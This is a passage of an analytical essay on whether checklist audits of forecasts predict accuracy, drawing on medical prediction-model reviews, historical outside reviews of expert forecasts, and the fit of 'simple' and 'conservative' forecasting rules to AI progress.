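Retel Helmrich, Mikolić and colleagues (2022), in *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?*, repeated the exercise for models that predict how patients will recover from a serious brain injury. They found 18 models in ten papers, and 245 tests on new patients. These are the medians:

| PROBAST rating | Tests | AUC on original patients | AUC on new patients | Change in advantage over a coin |
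|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 139 | 0.78 | 0.80 | +8% |
| High risk | 45 | 0.86 | 0.79 | −18% |
| Unclear | 61 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0% |

Retel Helmrich and colleagues concluded that lower quality goes with poorer performance on new patients. The last column supports them, though the high-risk models' accuracy fell further because it had looked better at the start. The column before it is much less clear. On new patients, the high-risk models were about as accurate as the low-risk models, and the models with unclear ratings did best. These comparisons are rough, because different models were tested on different patients. Still, the ratings seem to have been better at predicting how much developers overstated their models' accuracy than at predicting the accuracy itself. The same could be true of Venema and colleagues' result, because they also measured the loss in accuracy rather than the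 accuracy on new patients.

This suggests that an audit of forecasts may be a better test of whether forecasters deserve their confidence than of whether their forecasts are right. That would still be useful, because a government that learns its forecasters have exaggerated their accuracy can plan for a wider range of outcomes, even without a better central estimate.

The brain-injury study is small. Only two of the ten papers earned a low-risk rating, and Ewout Steyerberg, a co-author of the study, also co-authored both papers. He specializes in prediction methods, so they may well have deserved the rating. But the comparison depends heavily on the work of one group of researchers, who may have other strengths that the checklist doesn't measure.

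### When almost everything fails

In Venema's registry, 95% of the models failed, meaning they were rated high risk. The median loss was 11.7% for these models and 10.7% across all tests, so a doctor who learns that a model failed has hardly any reason to expect worse than usual. Learning that a model passed is far more informative. Ratings in some reviews are even more lopsided. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with acute on chronic liver failure* reports that 1,410 of 1,417 PROBAST assessments were high risk.

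Venema and colleagues write that a high failure rate may mean that most research in a field is bad, or that the checklist is too strict. They suggest that an intermediate rating might help.

The forecasting audits also lack scores for forecasts that turned out well. The climate chapter and the world polar bear report each violated 81% of the principles that the auditors felt able to rate, and the Beaufort Sea report violated 89%. Without scores for good forecasts, nobody can say whether 81% is bad. If good forecasts typically violate 75% of the principles, 81% is nearly normal.

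Agreement is also hard to measure when nearly every study gets the same rating. Venema's pairs of raters gave the same overall judgement 90% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 85% agreement, because two raters who each fail nearly every study will usually match. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* (2023), which gathered PROBAST ratings from 139 reviews, found lower kappas for the four areas of the checklist, between 0.04 and 0.26. For single questions, kappa ranged from −0.14 to 0.49.

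Expert raters in covid-19 research had a higher agreement score than Venema's raters, but they may have agreed no better. Working in 27 pairs, they assessed 760 prediction models, and their agreement on the overall judgement was about 0.8. That score is a version of kappa that takes no account of how lopsided the ratings are, and Venema's raters would also have scored at least 0.8 on it.

Both ways of counting are defensible. Ordinary kappa rightly gives raters no credit for failing every model, but when very few models are good, even careful raters have little chance to show that they can recognise one. The same applies to a forecasting audit in which four out of five items are violations. The auditors should publish how often both raters saw a violation, how often neither did and how often they disagreed, not just one percentage.

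### What goes wrong when auditors add up the items

The simplest problem is that a checklist can give equal weight to faults that differ in importance. Venema and colleagues complain that PROBAST gives the same weight to building a model on far too few patients as to leaving out some measures of its performance. Too small a sample can ruin the model, while leaving out those measures only means that readers know less about it.

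Items also overlap, so a study can lose several points for one underlying fault. A model built on few patients is likely to overfit, and choosing variables by testing them one at a time makes overfitting worse, as does failing to correct for it. A simple count would deduct three points for what is largely one problem. Venema's short version avoids this by waiving two of the items when the sample is large enough for overfitting to be negligible. Writing that rule required understanding how the faults interact. The climate auditors' four separate principles about comparing methods have no such provision.

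Missing information causes the largest distortions. In the knee-pain study, the experienced raters looked at whether recruiters could have known in advance which treatment the next patient would get. They judged one trial of the 56 to be at high risk and 13 at low risk, and they couldn't tell for the other 42. If an auditor counts missing information as failure, 77% of the trials fail this item, mostly because of what the researchers left out of their articles. If the auditor counts it as unknown, 2% fail.

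An unreported step may have been skipped, since researchers have a reason not to mention the steps they skipped. In the brain-injury study, models with unclear ratings kept their accuracy on new patients much better than high-risk models did, which suggests that some of the unreported work had been done. Venema and colleagues, however, found a median loss of 13.3% for unclear models, slightly worse than for high-risk ones, though from only six tests. It seems safest to report the unknown items separately and ask the researchers about them.

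The newest version of PROBAST moves further away from mechanical scoring. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) extends the checklist to medical prediction models built with AI, though it isn't meant for forecasts about AI. It has 16 questions about how researchers built a model and 18 about how they tested it, and raters judge the two separately. This matters because researchers can still test a badly built model well, and a doctor can then rely on the measured accuracy, whether it is high or low. One new question concerns data leakage, where information from the building stage gets into the test and makes the model look better than it is.

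In Venema's study, a "no" on one question automatically failed a whole area, but the checklist doesn't require this. Raters have to judge how serious the fault is. They may even change an overall rating from high risk to low, for instance if the researchers didn't test the model on outside patients but built it on a very large dataset and checked it carefully within that data.

This is more sensible than counting, but it will probably make it harder for raters to agree. Before training, Kaiser's raters agreed worst on the analysis questions (0.10), which need the most judgement, and best on the outcome questions (0.54), which need the least. The analysis questions also produced nearly all the high-risk ratings in Venema's study. So keeping only questions that anyone can answer, the easiest way to improve reliability, might remove the most useful part of the checklist.

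The questions in the new version also came from a vote. Moons and colleagues surveyed experts in three rounds, with 95 to 144 responding in each, and generally kept a question if at least 80% agreed to include it. This is a reasonable way to draft a checklist, but a question that most experts support may still not help separate accurate models from inaccurate ones.

### What would validate the forecasting audit

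Green and Armstrong's evidence for the 140 principles concerns individual principles. Even if following any one of them reduced forecast errors on average, the number of violations could still be a poor guide to accuracy, because a forecaster might follow a hundred minor principles and break the one that matters most for the problem.

To validate the total, researchers would have to do for forecasts what Venema and colleagues did for risk formulas. They could collect a few hundred old forecasts, have raters who don't know the outcomes score the methods used, and check whether forecasts with more violations had larger errors. They should also check whether the forecasters with more violations were more overconfident, since the brain-injury results suggest that a checklist may detect overconfidence more easily than error. Company sales forecasts would be convenient to start with, because few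 raters will remember what a particular firm sold in 2009.

An auditor who treats a count of violations as evidence that a forecast is inaccurate should be able to cite a study linking the two, preferably from the same field. The medical researchers didn't assume that a result about heart disease would hold for brain injuries, even though studies of both involve patients and use the same statistical methods.

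## When have outside reviews of expert forecasts helped?

Nobody has shown that a forecasting checklist can identify inaccurate forecasts, but outsiders have reviewed experts' work in other ways. Five well-known cases concern reactor accidents, world energy supply, past temperatures, the UN climate panel's procedures and the covid-19 epidemic. The most useful reviewers worked out which parts of the experts' results to distrust. Misleading reviewers usually found a real fault, then assumed without checking that it invalidated the whole result.

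### Reactor accidents

In the early 1970s no commercial reactor had melted down, so US officials who wanted to know the risk had to calculate it. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took about 60 people three years. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the team. They traced thousands of chains of failures that could melt a reactor's core, and combined the failure rates of pumps, valves and human operators into a probability for each chain. They estimated the total probability of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and gave an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. In the summary, they wrote that an accident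 at any of 100 reactors was about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor was.

Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. The commission then appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. Some had criticized the study, some had defended it and others were new to the dispute. They spent a year on the review, with help from regulators, industry and critics.

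In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) couldn't tell whether the estimate by Rasmussen's team was too high or too low, but they were certain that its margin of error was too narrow. They found faults in both directions. Rasmussen's team had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which made the risk look too high. The team had also dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safety systems, and this made the risk look too low. For example, if two pumps each fail 1 time in 100, independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood that disables both, the risk of losing them is about eleven times as high.

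There was too little operating experience to show how likely a meltdown was. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without one, but even if each reactor had a 1 in 100 chance of melting down every year, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing no meltdowns in that time.

Lewis and colleagues nevertheless thought the method was sound and told the commission to use it more, especially to compare different kinds of accidents. They also pointed out that Rasmussen's team had found that small coolant leaks and human errors contributed a lot to the risk, but the commission's research and inspection priorities didn't reflect this.

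The commission accepted the findings in January 1979. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), told Congress that the commission had withdrawn its endorsement of the summary and no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable, but supported wider use of the method. Ten weeks later a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Coolant drained away, operators misread their instruments and part of the core melted. In *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history for the commission, Bartel (2016) notes that Rasmussen's team hadn't predicted that exact sequence but had identified small leaks as a danger.

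It is still hard to say whether the estimate was too high or too low. Analysts at EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, were bolder than Lewis's panel. They argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the true risk was at most four times the estimate and probably well below it. Robert Budnitz, who served on the panel and later ran the commission's research office, said in 2015 that the accident frequencies were "more or less right".

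By the time of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the world's reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate of 1 meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, that implies 0.7 meltdowns. Excluding Chernobyl, whose design the study didn't cover, there had been two such accidents, including Fukushima, which is well within the study's margin of error. But three cores melted at Fukushima after the tsunami, so counting cores instead of accidents gives four, slightly outside the margin. Whether the estimate held up therefore depends on how one counts a common-cause failure, the kind of event that Lewis's panel thought the study had handled badly.

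### World energy supply

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, spent seven years studying the world's energy future. More than 140 scientists took part. The team used three linked computer models to produce a high and a low scenario for energy use up to 2030, and published them in 1981. One widely publicized conclusion implied building a nuclear plant every few days for fifty years.

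Bill Keepin came to the institute that year to work on the models. In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, Keepin (1983) tried to reproduce the energy supply figures without the models, using the lists of inputs, the printed results and a hand calculator. For oil, he used up the cheapest category first, as fast as the input limits allowed, then moved on to the next cheapest. His curves matched the computer's almost exactly. A journal version, *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (Keepin, 1984), concluded that several principal results were "effectively prescribed informally in input data". Brian Wynne, who studied the use of science in policy, published a companion article on how the institute had come to present such results as objective analysis.

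Keepin also found that small changes in the inputs could change the results greatly. The scenarios relied heavily on the fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses. Electricity was assumed to cost $143 per kilowatt-year from a breeder and $136 from an ordinary reactor, rising to $146 when the cheap uranium ran out. Breeders were then 2% cheaper, so the model added them at the maximum rate. The low scenario for Latin America assumed that 1.6% of the uranium was cheap. Raising that share to 8.7% removed breeders from the scenario.

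Wolf Häfele, who had led the study, and his colleague Hans-Holger Rogner answered by rerunning the model. Keepin had claimed that nuclear power would vanish from the North American low scenario if it cost 16% more and the limit on coal mining rose by 7%. In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?* (1984), they found that nuclear power shrank but did not disappear. They also showed that Keepin's 7% was the increase in the total over fifty years, and that the coal limit for 2030 alone had risen by almost 40%.

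That was a serious mistake, and Keepin might have caught it by running the model himself. But the rerun also supported his main point, because a modest change in cost cut nuclear output in 2030 by two-thirds. With coal up by 7%, it fell from 491 gigawatts to 160.

Häfele and Rogner also protested that the scenarios weren't forecasts. Leo Schrattenholzer, another member of the team, gave a different account in *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992* (1993). He recalled that the designers had put a 50% probability on actual energy use falling between the high and low scenarios, which is a forecast that people can check.

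The low scenario forecast total energy consumption well. It was close to actual consumption up to 1990, and its regional figures for 2020 add up to the equivalent of 13.4 billion tonnes of oil, when the world used between 13 and 14 billion. Its biggest error was on nuclear power. By 1992, its nuclear figure for 2020 was at least three times the typical projection from other forecasters.

Keepin had called the supply projections opinion rather than credible analysis. He took the demand figures as given, so the accurate total isn't evidence against his critique. The projection that failed worst was one he had examined. Still, a reader who dismissed the whole study because of his critique would also have dismissed a good forecast of demand.

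### The hockey stick

In 1998 and 1999, Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes used tree rings, ice cores and other natural records to estimate past temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere. Their graph sloped gently downward for centuries and then rose sharply in the twentieth century, like a hockey stick lying on its side. Although the graph was not a forecast, many people used it to judge how unusual recent warming was.

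Stephen McIntyre, who had worked in mineral exploration, and the economist Ross McKitrick tried to reproduce Mann's results. Mann cooperated at first and then became reluctant to share data and code, but the two still found a real error in how his team had combined the records. The team used principal components analysis, which looks for patterns that explain as much of the variation as possible. Analysts normally measure each record's variation from its long-term average, but Mann's team had measured it from its twentieth-century average.

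For example, a hypothetical tree-ring record that stays at 0 for 500 years and at 1 for the last 100 has an average squared distance of 0.14 from its long-term average. Its average squared distance from the last century's average is 0.83, six times as large. The two figures are equal for a record whose average does not shift in the last century. The method therefore gave extra weight to records shaped like hockey sticks.

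They also disputed an accuracy test in which 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no improvement over guessing the average. According to Vipul Naik's *The insularity critique of climate science*, the reconstruction scored 0.48, and Mann's team had treated any score above 0 as significant. McIntyre calculated that the threshold should be 0.54 because random data could score well by chance, and even two of Mann's defenders calculated a threshold of 0.52. Naik admitted that he couldn't resolve the statistics himself and had relied on a book by one of Mann's critics.

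Two groups reported to Congress in 2006. The US National Academies appointed one of them, a panel of climate scientists and statisticians led by Gerald North. The panel agreed that the method was biased and that Mann's team had understated the uncertainty. They then asked how much the bias mattered, and noted that reconstructions made without principal components looked similar. They had high confidence that recent decades were the warmest in 400 years and thought it plausible that they were the warmest in a thousand, but had little confidence in claims about a single decade or year that far back.

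The statistician Edward Wegman led the other group, which had no climate scientists. The group found McIntyre and McKitrick's criticisms "valid and compelling", and its complaint that Mann's field had little contact with mainstream statisticians seems fair. But it didn't work out how correcting the error would change the graph. Instead it mapped who had written papers with whom, found 43 co-authors of Mann's, and suggested that supposedly independent studies might not be independent. That is worth checking, but most people in a small field have worked together, and a map of co-authors doesn't show whether their results share an error. A journal later retracted a paper based on the co-author analysis because the paper contained copied text.

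Eugene Wahl and Caspar Ammann did the missing calculation in 2007. Correcting the method and data raised the estimates for the early fifteenth century by 0.05 to 0.10°C, but the twentieth-century rise still stood out. A 2005 study by Anders Moberg and colleagues changed the picture more. It found larger natural swings between warm and cold centuries, so earlier temperatures had been less steady than Mann's graph showed. In 2019 the PAGES 2k Consortium, an international group, applied seven methods to a much larger collection of records and again found that the fastest sustained warming of the last 2,000 years occurred in the late twentieth century. McIntyre and McKitrick were right about the method, but some readers wrongly inferred from their criticism that the hockey stick was an artefact.

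### The climate panel's procedures

The UN climate panel stated in its 2007 assessment that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim, which came from a campaign group's report, was badly wrong, and reviewers had questioned it before publication. In 2010, three years after Green and Armstrong audited a chapter of the same assessment, the UN and the panel's chairman asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review how the panel worked.

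The economist Harold Shapiro led a committee of twelve, including the climate modeller Syukuro Manabe, that reviewed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They interviewed participants and studied the panel's rules, but didn't reassess the science or rerun any models. In *Climate Change Assessments* (2010), they concluded that the process had worked well overall but needed stronger management and more careful handling of reviewers' comments. They also thought that the group covering the effects of climate change had expressed high confidence in some statements with little evidence, and had made others too vague to disprove.

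The panel adopted many of the recommendations over the next two years. It set up an executive committee, a policy on conflicts of interest and a procedure for correcting errors. In new guidance, it told authors to explain how much evidence they had, how consistent it was, and why they chose a given level of confidence. But it declined to appoint an executive director, and it filled the executive committee with its own officers, although Shapiro's committee had wanted some outsiders.

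Nobody compared error rates before and after the review, so we don't know whether the forecasts improved. The later assessments contained no blunder as notorious as the one about the glaciers, but such blunders are rare anyway. The review probably made the panel's confidence ratings easier to interpret. It provided no evidence on whether the temperature forecasts were accurate, and Shapiro's committee didn't suggest that it had.

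### Imperial College's epidemic model

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London estimated that covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody did anything to stop it. The government ordered a lockdown a week later, so nobody can compare that forecast with what happened. Ferguson then said the model was thousands of lines of undocumented code, written more than 13 years earlier for influenza.

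The team published a tidied version of the program in late April. An anonymous software engineer, writing on the website Lockdown Sceptics, pointed out that it could give different answers when run twice with the same settings. This was a defect, because it makes other bugs harder to find. But the model also deliberately simulated chance events, and its users averaged many runs to smooth them out. To discredit the forecast, the engineer needed to show that the defect substantially changed the average. The engineer didn't show this, but ended the article by calling for an end to funding for academic epidemiology.

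Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, ran the public code and compared its output with the main tables in the March report. Most of the differences were under 5%. His check showed that the code roughly reproduced the published numbers, but not that those numbers were good forecasts.

Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) tested CovidSim's assumptions in *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* by varying the model's inputs over many runs. Of 940 parameters, 19 mattered most, and three accounted for up to two-thirds of the variation in the results: the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the delay before people with symptoms isolate, and the effectiveness of social distancing. The model could amplify uncertainty about the inputs by up to 300%.

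Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) at Edinburgh University also reran the program. They reported in the *BMJ* that it would have matched the first wave well if each early case had infected about 3.5 others. Ferguson's team had used values from 2.0 to 2.6. So a warning that the virus might spread faster than the modellers assumed would have helped a government more than criticism of the code.

### Comparing the reviews

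| Review | Did the reviewers rerun or rebuild the work? | Did they know the subject? | Did their conclusions stay within what they had checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | Checked selected calculations | Yes | Yes |
| Keepin | Rebuilt it by hand | Yes | Mostly |
| National Academies panel | Tested the disputed step | Yes | Yes |
| Wegman's group | Tested the disputed step | Statistics only | No |
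| InterAcademy Council | No | Partly | Yes |
| Lockdown Sceptics article | Inspected the code | Software only | No |
| Eglen | Reran it | Computing only | Yes |
| Edeling and colleagues | Reran it many times | Partly | Yes |

Access to the model helps, but it doesn't ensure a good review. Keepin could find the 2% cost advantage only because he had the input files, and McIntyre would have needed less time if Mann had fully cooperated. However, Eglen and the anonymous engineer had the same public code, and their reviews were not equally good. The InterAcademy Council didn't need a model, because it was reviewing procedures.

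Rerunning the work matters most when a reviewer claims that a fault changes the result. One rerun exposed Keepin's error about coal, and another showed that the biased method had changed the hockey stick only slightly. An outside critic has since rerun the timeline model behind AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. A rerun isn't always possible. Lewis and colleagues found the reactor study's calculations very difficult to follow, but their review could still be useful because they didn't claim to know the size or direction of the error.

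How much subject knowledge a reviewer needs depends on the question. Eglen didn't have to be an epidemiologist to compare two tables. Wegman's group could recognise the statistical error without knowing about tree rings, but needed climate scientists to judge whether other evidence supported the graph. The National Academies panel had both kinds of expert and gave Congress a better answer. This comparison covers only one pair of reviews, though, and the two groups also differed in other ways.

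In these cases, reviews with a limited remit have held up most consistently. Lewis's panel, the InterAcademy Council and Eglen all drew conclusions only about what they had examined, and later events gave little reason to retract them. A narrow review can still mislead if readers apply its conclusions too broadly. Lewis had to explain on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that his panel had no reason to think the risk of an accident was either overstated or understated.

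The case for making recommendations instead of passing a verdict is weaker. The nuclear regulators and the climate panel acted on recommendations, but they had commissioned the reviews, and people who ask for advice are more likely to take it. Nobody had asked Keepin for a verdict, yet his main finding held up. Hostile criticism can also make experts worse at listening. Lewis and colleagues complained that sensible comments on reactor safety were getting lost among the many poor ones, and that some of the commission's staff had developed a "siege mentality".

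These five famous cases were chosen with their outcomes already known, so they can't prove a rule. Careful reviews that find nothing wrong with a forecast seldom become famous, and neither do bad reviews that everyone ignores. A proper test would start from a complete list, such as every forecast review the National Academies carried out in one decade. Researchers would record each review's access, membership and remit before looking up how the forecast turned out.

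## Do the rules to keep forecasts simple and conservative hold for AI?

Forecasts of fast AI progress are likely to lose points on the checklist's principles of keeping methods simple and being conservative under uncertainty. Both are decent defaults. But neither specifies whether to hold AI's abilities constant or their rate of growth, and over two years the resulting forecasts can differ by a factor of ten. A forecast of no change has recently done very badly on one prominent test of AI, though some well-known forecasts of rapid progress have failed too.

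### Simple methods

Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, call a method simple if the people who use the forecast can understand it, however many variables it has. They found 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods in 32 papers. The simple method was more accurate, or about as accurate, in 81 of the comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average. They call these assessments crude, because the papers defined simplicity in different ways.

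Much of the evidence comes from the M competitions, in which entrants forecast the same large collection of time series, mostly from business and economics. Green and Armstrong calculate that the errors of simple methods were 34% smaller than those of complex methods in the first competition (1982), 27% smaller in the second (1993) and only about 1% smaller in the third (2000). They suggest that entrants had learned by then to build on the simple methods. Complex methods took the top two places in the fourth competition. Machine learning won the fifth, but only 7.5% of the teams beat a very simple benchmark. So it is reasonable to distrust an untested complex method, but not one that has beaten a simple benchmark on new data.

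Newer results are also mixed. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) compared TimesFM-3, a large neural network that Google trained on more than a trillion data points, with standard statistical methods on 7,200 artificial series. At 12 steps ahead, the network's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for that kind of series, while every statistical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error on at least one kind. But one statistical method was 21–24% more accurate than the network on some seasonal data. In a longer test, three such networks forecast a decline for a series that had grown and then levelled off. That mistake is worrying for forecasts of test scores, which level off as they approach 100%.

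The forecasts "AI will stay as capable as it is now" and "AI's abilities will double every seven months" are both simple by Green and Armstrong's definition, so the simplicity rule doesn't favor either one. It does count against a simulation with dozens of assumptions about how AI might speed up AI research, unless its builders can show that the detail improves the forecast.

### The Golden Rule

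In *Golden rule of forecasting*, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) proposed "be conservative" as a rule for every forecasting problem and derived 28 guidelines from it. They found 105 papers that compared a more conservative procedure with a less conservative one, and the more conservative procedure did at least as well in 102 of them. Following a guideline reduced errors by 31% on average.

*Golden rule of forecasting rearticulated* (Green, Armstrong and Graefe, 2015), a reply to critics, reports that breaking a single guideline is likely to increase error by 44%. This is the same result as a 31% reduction in error from following a guideline, since an error that falls from 100 to 69 has to rise by about 45% to return to 100. The average counts every guideline equally, even one that rests on a single study. Another average in the paper, which gives more weight to the types of method with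 more papers, puts the increase at 32%. The paper found no evidence for seven of the guidelines.

Many of the guidelines have little to do with predicting small changes. For example, one is to combine independent forecasts from several people (15% less error), and another is to ask experts for similar past cases (57% less error, from three papers). A forecaster could follow both and still conclude that AI will advance very quickly.

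Armstrong and colleagues first took conservatism to mean forecasting less change when uncertainty is high. They dropped this narrower idea because forecasting a small change isn't conservative if the evidence points to a large one. In one of their examples, a baked-bean seller with a small market share who cuts the price by 20% shouldn't forecast unchanged sales. They also say that forecasting a slowdown without strong evidence would not be conservative for Moore's Law, which they describe as a doubling of computer performance roughly every two years. By their new definition, a forecast is conservative if it agrees with everything known about the situation and about forecasting methods.

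The auditors in the polar bear dispute had relied on the narrower idea. The new definition is more sensible, but it makes forecasts much harder to audit, because someone who expects rapid AI progress and someone who doesn't can both claim that their forecasts are consistent with everything known.

Even with Moore's Law, whether the trend was continuing when the Golden Rule appeared depended on which measure one used. Doubling every two years means growth of 41% a year. According to the textbook *Computer Architecture* by John Hennessy and David Patterson, the performance of a single processor grew by about 52% a year until 2003, but by only 12% a year from 2011 to 2015. Meanwhile, the number of transistors on a chip kept rising quickly.

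### The critics and the reply

The journal printed several commentaries with the article. In the most detailed criticism, *Is there a Golden Rule?*, Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) broadly accepted the advice but thought forecasters shouldn't apply it automatically. They tested several methods on 998 monthly series from the third M competition. A damped trend, which fades over time, flattening the forecast, did best overall. ARIMA, a more elaborate method that predicts a series from its own past values and errors, came second in almost every group of series. Where the ranking of methods was stable over time, ARIMA was about 35% more accurate than some simpler methods.

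Green and colleagues answered that the damped trend method had won and satisfied most of the relevant guidelines, so the example supported their rule. But Fildes and Petropoulos had classed the version they tested as failing the rule, because it allowed for both a trend and a seasonal pattern. If forecasting specialists can't agree on whether a standard method is conservative, two auditors of an AI forecast probably won't either.

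Fildes and Petropoulos's other example used petrol price data from a textbook that Fildes had co-written. The Golden Rule tells forecasters to shrink the estimated effect of each cause when they are uncertain about it, or even to weight all causes equally. Equal weights did worse overall than an ordinary statistical fit, especially with more data and at longer horizons. The reply accepted that adding the textbook to the evidence would change the count of papers from 102–3 to 102–4. The change is small, but the count doesn't help anyone judge whether AI is one of the exceptions.

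Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, was more sympathetic. Everette Gardner had helped develop the damped trend, and in an earlier study had let software choose how much damping each of 3,003 series needed. The software left a strong trend undamped in only about 12% of them. Gardner also quoted a warning from Stephen Schnaars, who reviewed thirty years of forecasts about new technologies and markets and found that those based on accelerating growth had led to the largest errors. This is a good reason to start out sceptical of any forecast of steep growth, including one about AI.

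However, Gardner thought one guideline was too cautious. Under it, when a forecast extends further into the future than the data extend into the past, forecasters should consider fading the trend toward zero and averaging it with trends from similar cases. Gardner forecasts how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers will redeem, and after a merger there is often little relevant history but strong reason to expect growth. The guideline's reported 43% reduction in error comes from one study of sales of new medicines. That study tested averaging with similar products and provides no evidence for fading the trend. In reply, Green and colleagues asked who would trust a 50-year forecast of dramatic change based on five years of data. Few people would, but it doesn't follow that the best forecast for next year is no change.

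### No change in what?

Green and Armstrong note that "no change" usually means no change from the current level but sometimes means no change from the long-term trend. For something that grows exponentially, these are very different forecasts.

Suppose a measure of AI ability stands at 100 and has been doubling every 7 months, roughly the rate METR reported in 2025 for the length of tasks that AI models could complete. The table compares four forecasts for 24 months ahead with three possible outcomes: doubling continues at the same pace, speeds up to every 4 months, or slows to every 14 months.

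| What the forecaster holds constant | Forecast | Every 7 months (result: 1,077) | Every 4 months (result: 6,400) | Every 14 months (result: 328) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The level | 100 | 11 times too low | 64 times too low | 3.3 times too low |
| The amount gained in two years | 191 | 5.6 times too low | 34 times too low | 1.7 times too low |
| The growth rate, less a tenth each month | 227 | 4.7 times too low | 28 times too low | 1.4 times too low |
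| The growth rate | 1,077 | exact | 5.9 times too low | 3.3 times too high |

If doubling continues every 7 months, a forecast that holds the level constant is too low by a factor of about 11, and one that holds the growth rate constant is exactly right. If doubling speeds up to every 4 months, even the constant-growth forecast is too low by a factor of about 6. If doubling slows to every 14 months, the damped forecast in the third row is the most accurate.

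How one measures error matters too. In the last column, the constant-level and constant-growth forecasts are wrong by the same factor, but the constant-level forecast misses by 228 points and the constant-growth forecast by 749. An auditor who measures error in points rather than as a ratio will therefore prefer the constant-level forecast.

Choosing a row in this table requires some knowledge of why the measure has been growing. The Golden Rule's guidelines partly account for this. Under one of them, forecasters should use the longest series of "valid and relevant" data, since anyone who can pick the starting date can influence the result. (In one study, a forecast of fertility rose with 5 years of data and fell with 30.) But if AI progress has recently sped up, a long series will mostly describe the slower period, and only someone who knows what caused the change can judge whether the old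 data are still relevant. Gardner points out that a lasting change in a trend at first looks like a brief departure from it.

Cherifa (2026), in *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win*, tested how underestimating trends affects forecast accuracy, using Chronos, another neural network trained on many series, and 36 real series on subjects such as energy, weather and finance. One version of Chronos had a lower average error than four standard methods. It beat them on 78% of the series with weaker trends but on only 44% of those with stronger ones. On artificial series with exponential growth, its forecasts rose at only 36% of the true rate, whereas those of a much simpler smoothing method rose at 98%. The complex method was therefore conservative and the simple one wasn't, so a forecaster can't always follow both rules. None of the series measured AI progress, but the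 result suggests that shrinking a trend helps most when the trend is weak.

### What happened with AI

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) reported that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. A forecast of no change would have been wrong by about 39 percentage points after about a year.

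The index was new in October 2025 and had no trend to extend, so fading the trend toward zero would have meant forecasting no change from 2.5%. The other half of that guideline, averaging with similar cases, would have worked better if the forecaster had looked at how quickly scores rose on earlier tests of AI agents. But choosing those tests takes someone who knows which ones resemble freelance work.

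There are now two scores, which support very different forecasts for late 2027 and aren't enough to choose between them. If the score stays the same, it will be 41%. If it rises by as many points as last year, it will be 80%. If it multiplies by the same factor as last year, it will be 682%, which is impossible. A common way around this is to multiply the odds of success instead. They rose from about 1:39 to 0.7:1, and multiplying them by the same factor again gives a score of 95%.

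The index is also a somewhat unfair test of the no-change forecast. Researchers tend to build new benchmarks from tasks that current AI can't do, so scores start low and have room to rise. Benchmarks where AI has stopped improving probably get less attention.

In other cases, forecasting no change would have been wiser. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but at the end of 2020 it had none in service. These were judgements or promises, not based on any measured trend. The Golden Rule's guidelines against relying on unaided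 judgement would have helped here.

Measured trends can also mislead. *AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, reported that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. One of the latest runs in their data was for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind announced in October 2017. At that rate, the largest run 31 months later, in May 2020, should have used about 550 times as much computing power. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model released that month and one of the largest of its time, used only about twice as much. A forecast that extended the trend would have been too high by a factor of more than 200, while a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of about 2.

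Little in the curve itself suggested that growth might slow, but the cost of the computing did. Chips were getting cheaper far more slowly than training runs were growing, so to keep up the trend, developers would have had to multiply their spending several times over every year. Armstrong and colleagues recommend asking experts which causes are pushing a series up or down before extending it. For AI, that seems more useful than a general preference for small changes.

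### Caution about a danger

Cochran and the polar bear auditors disagreed about whether being conservative meant protecting the bears or forecasting little change. The same conflict arises with forecasts of dangerous AI abilities, because someone who assumes little change may not prepare in time.

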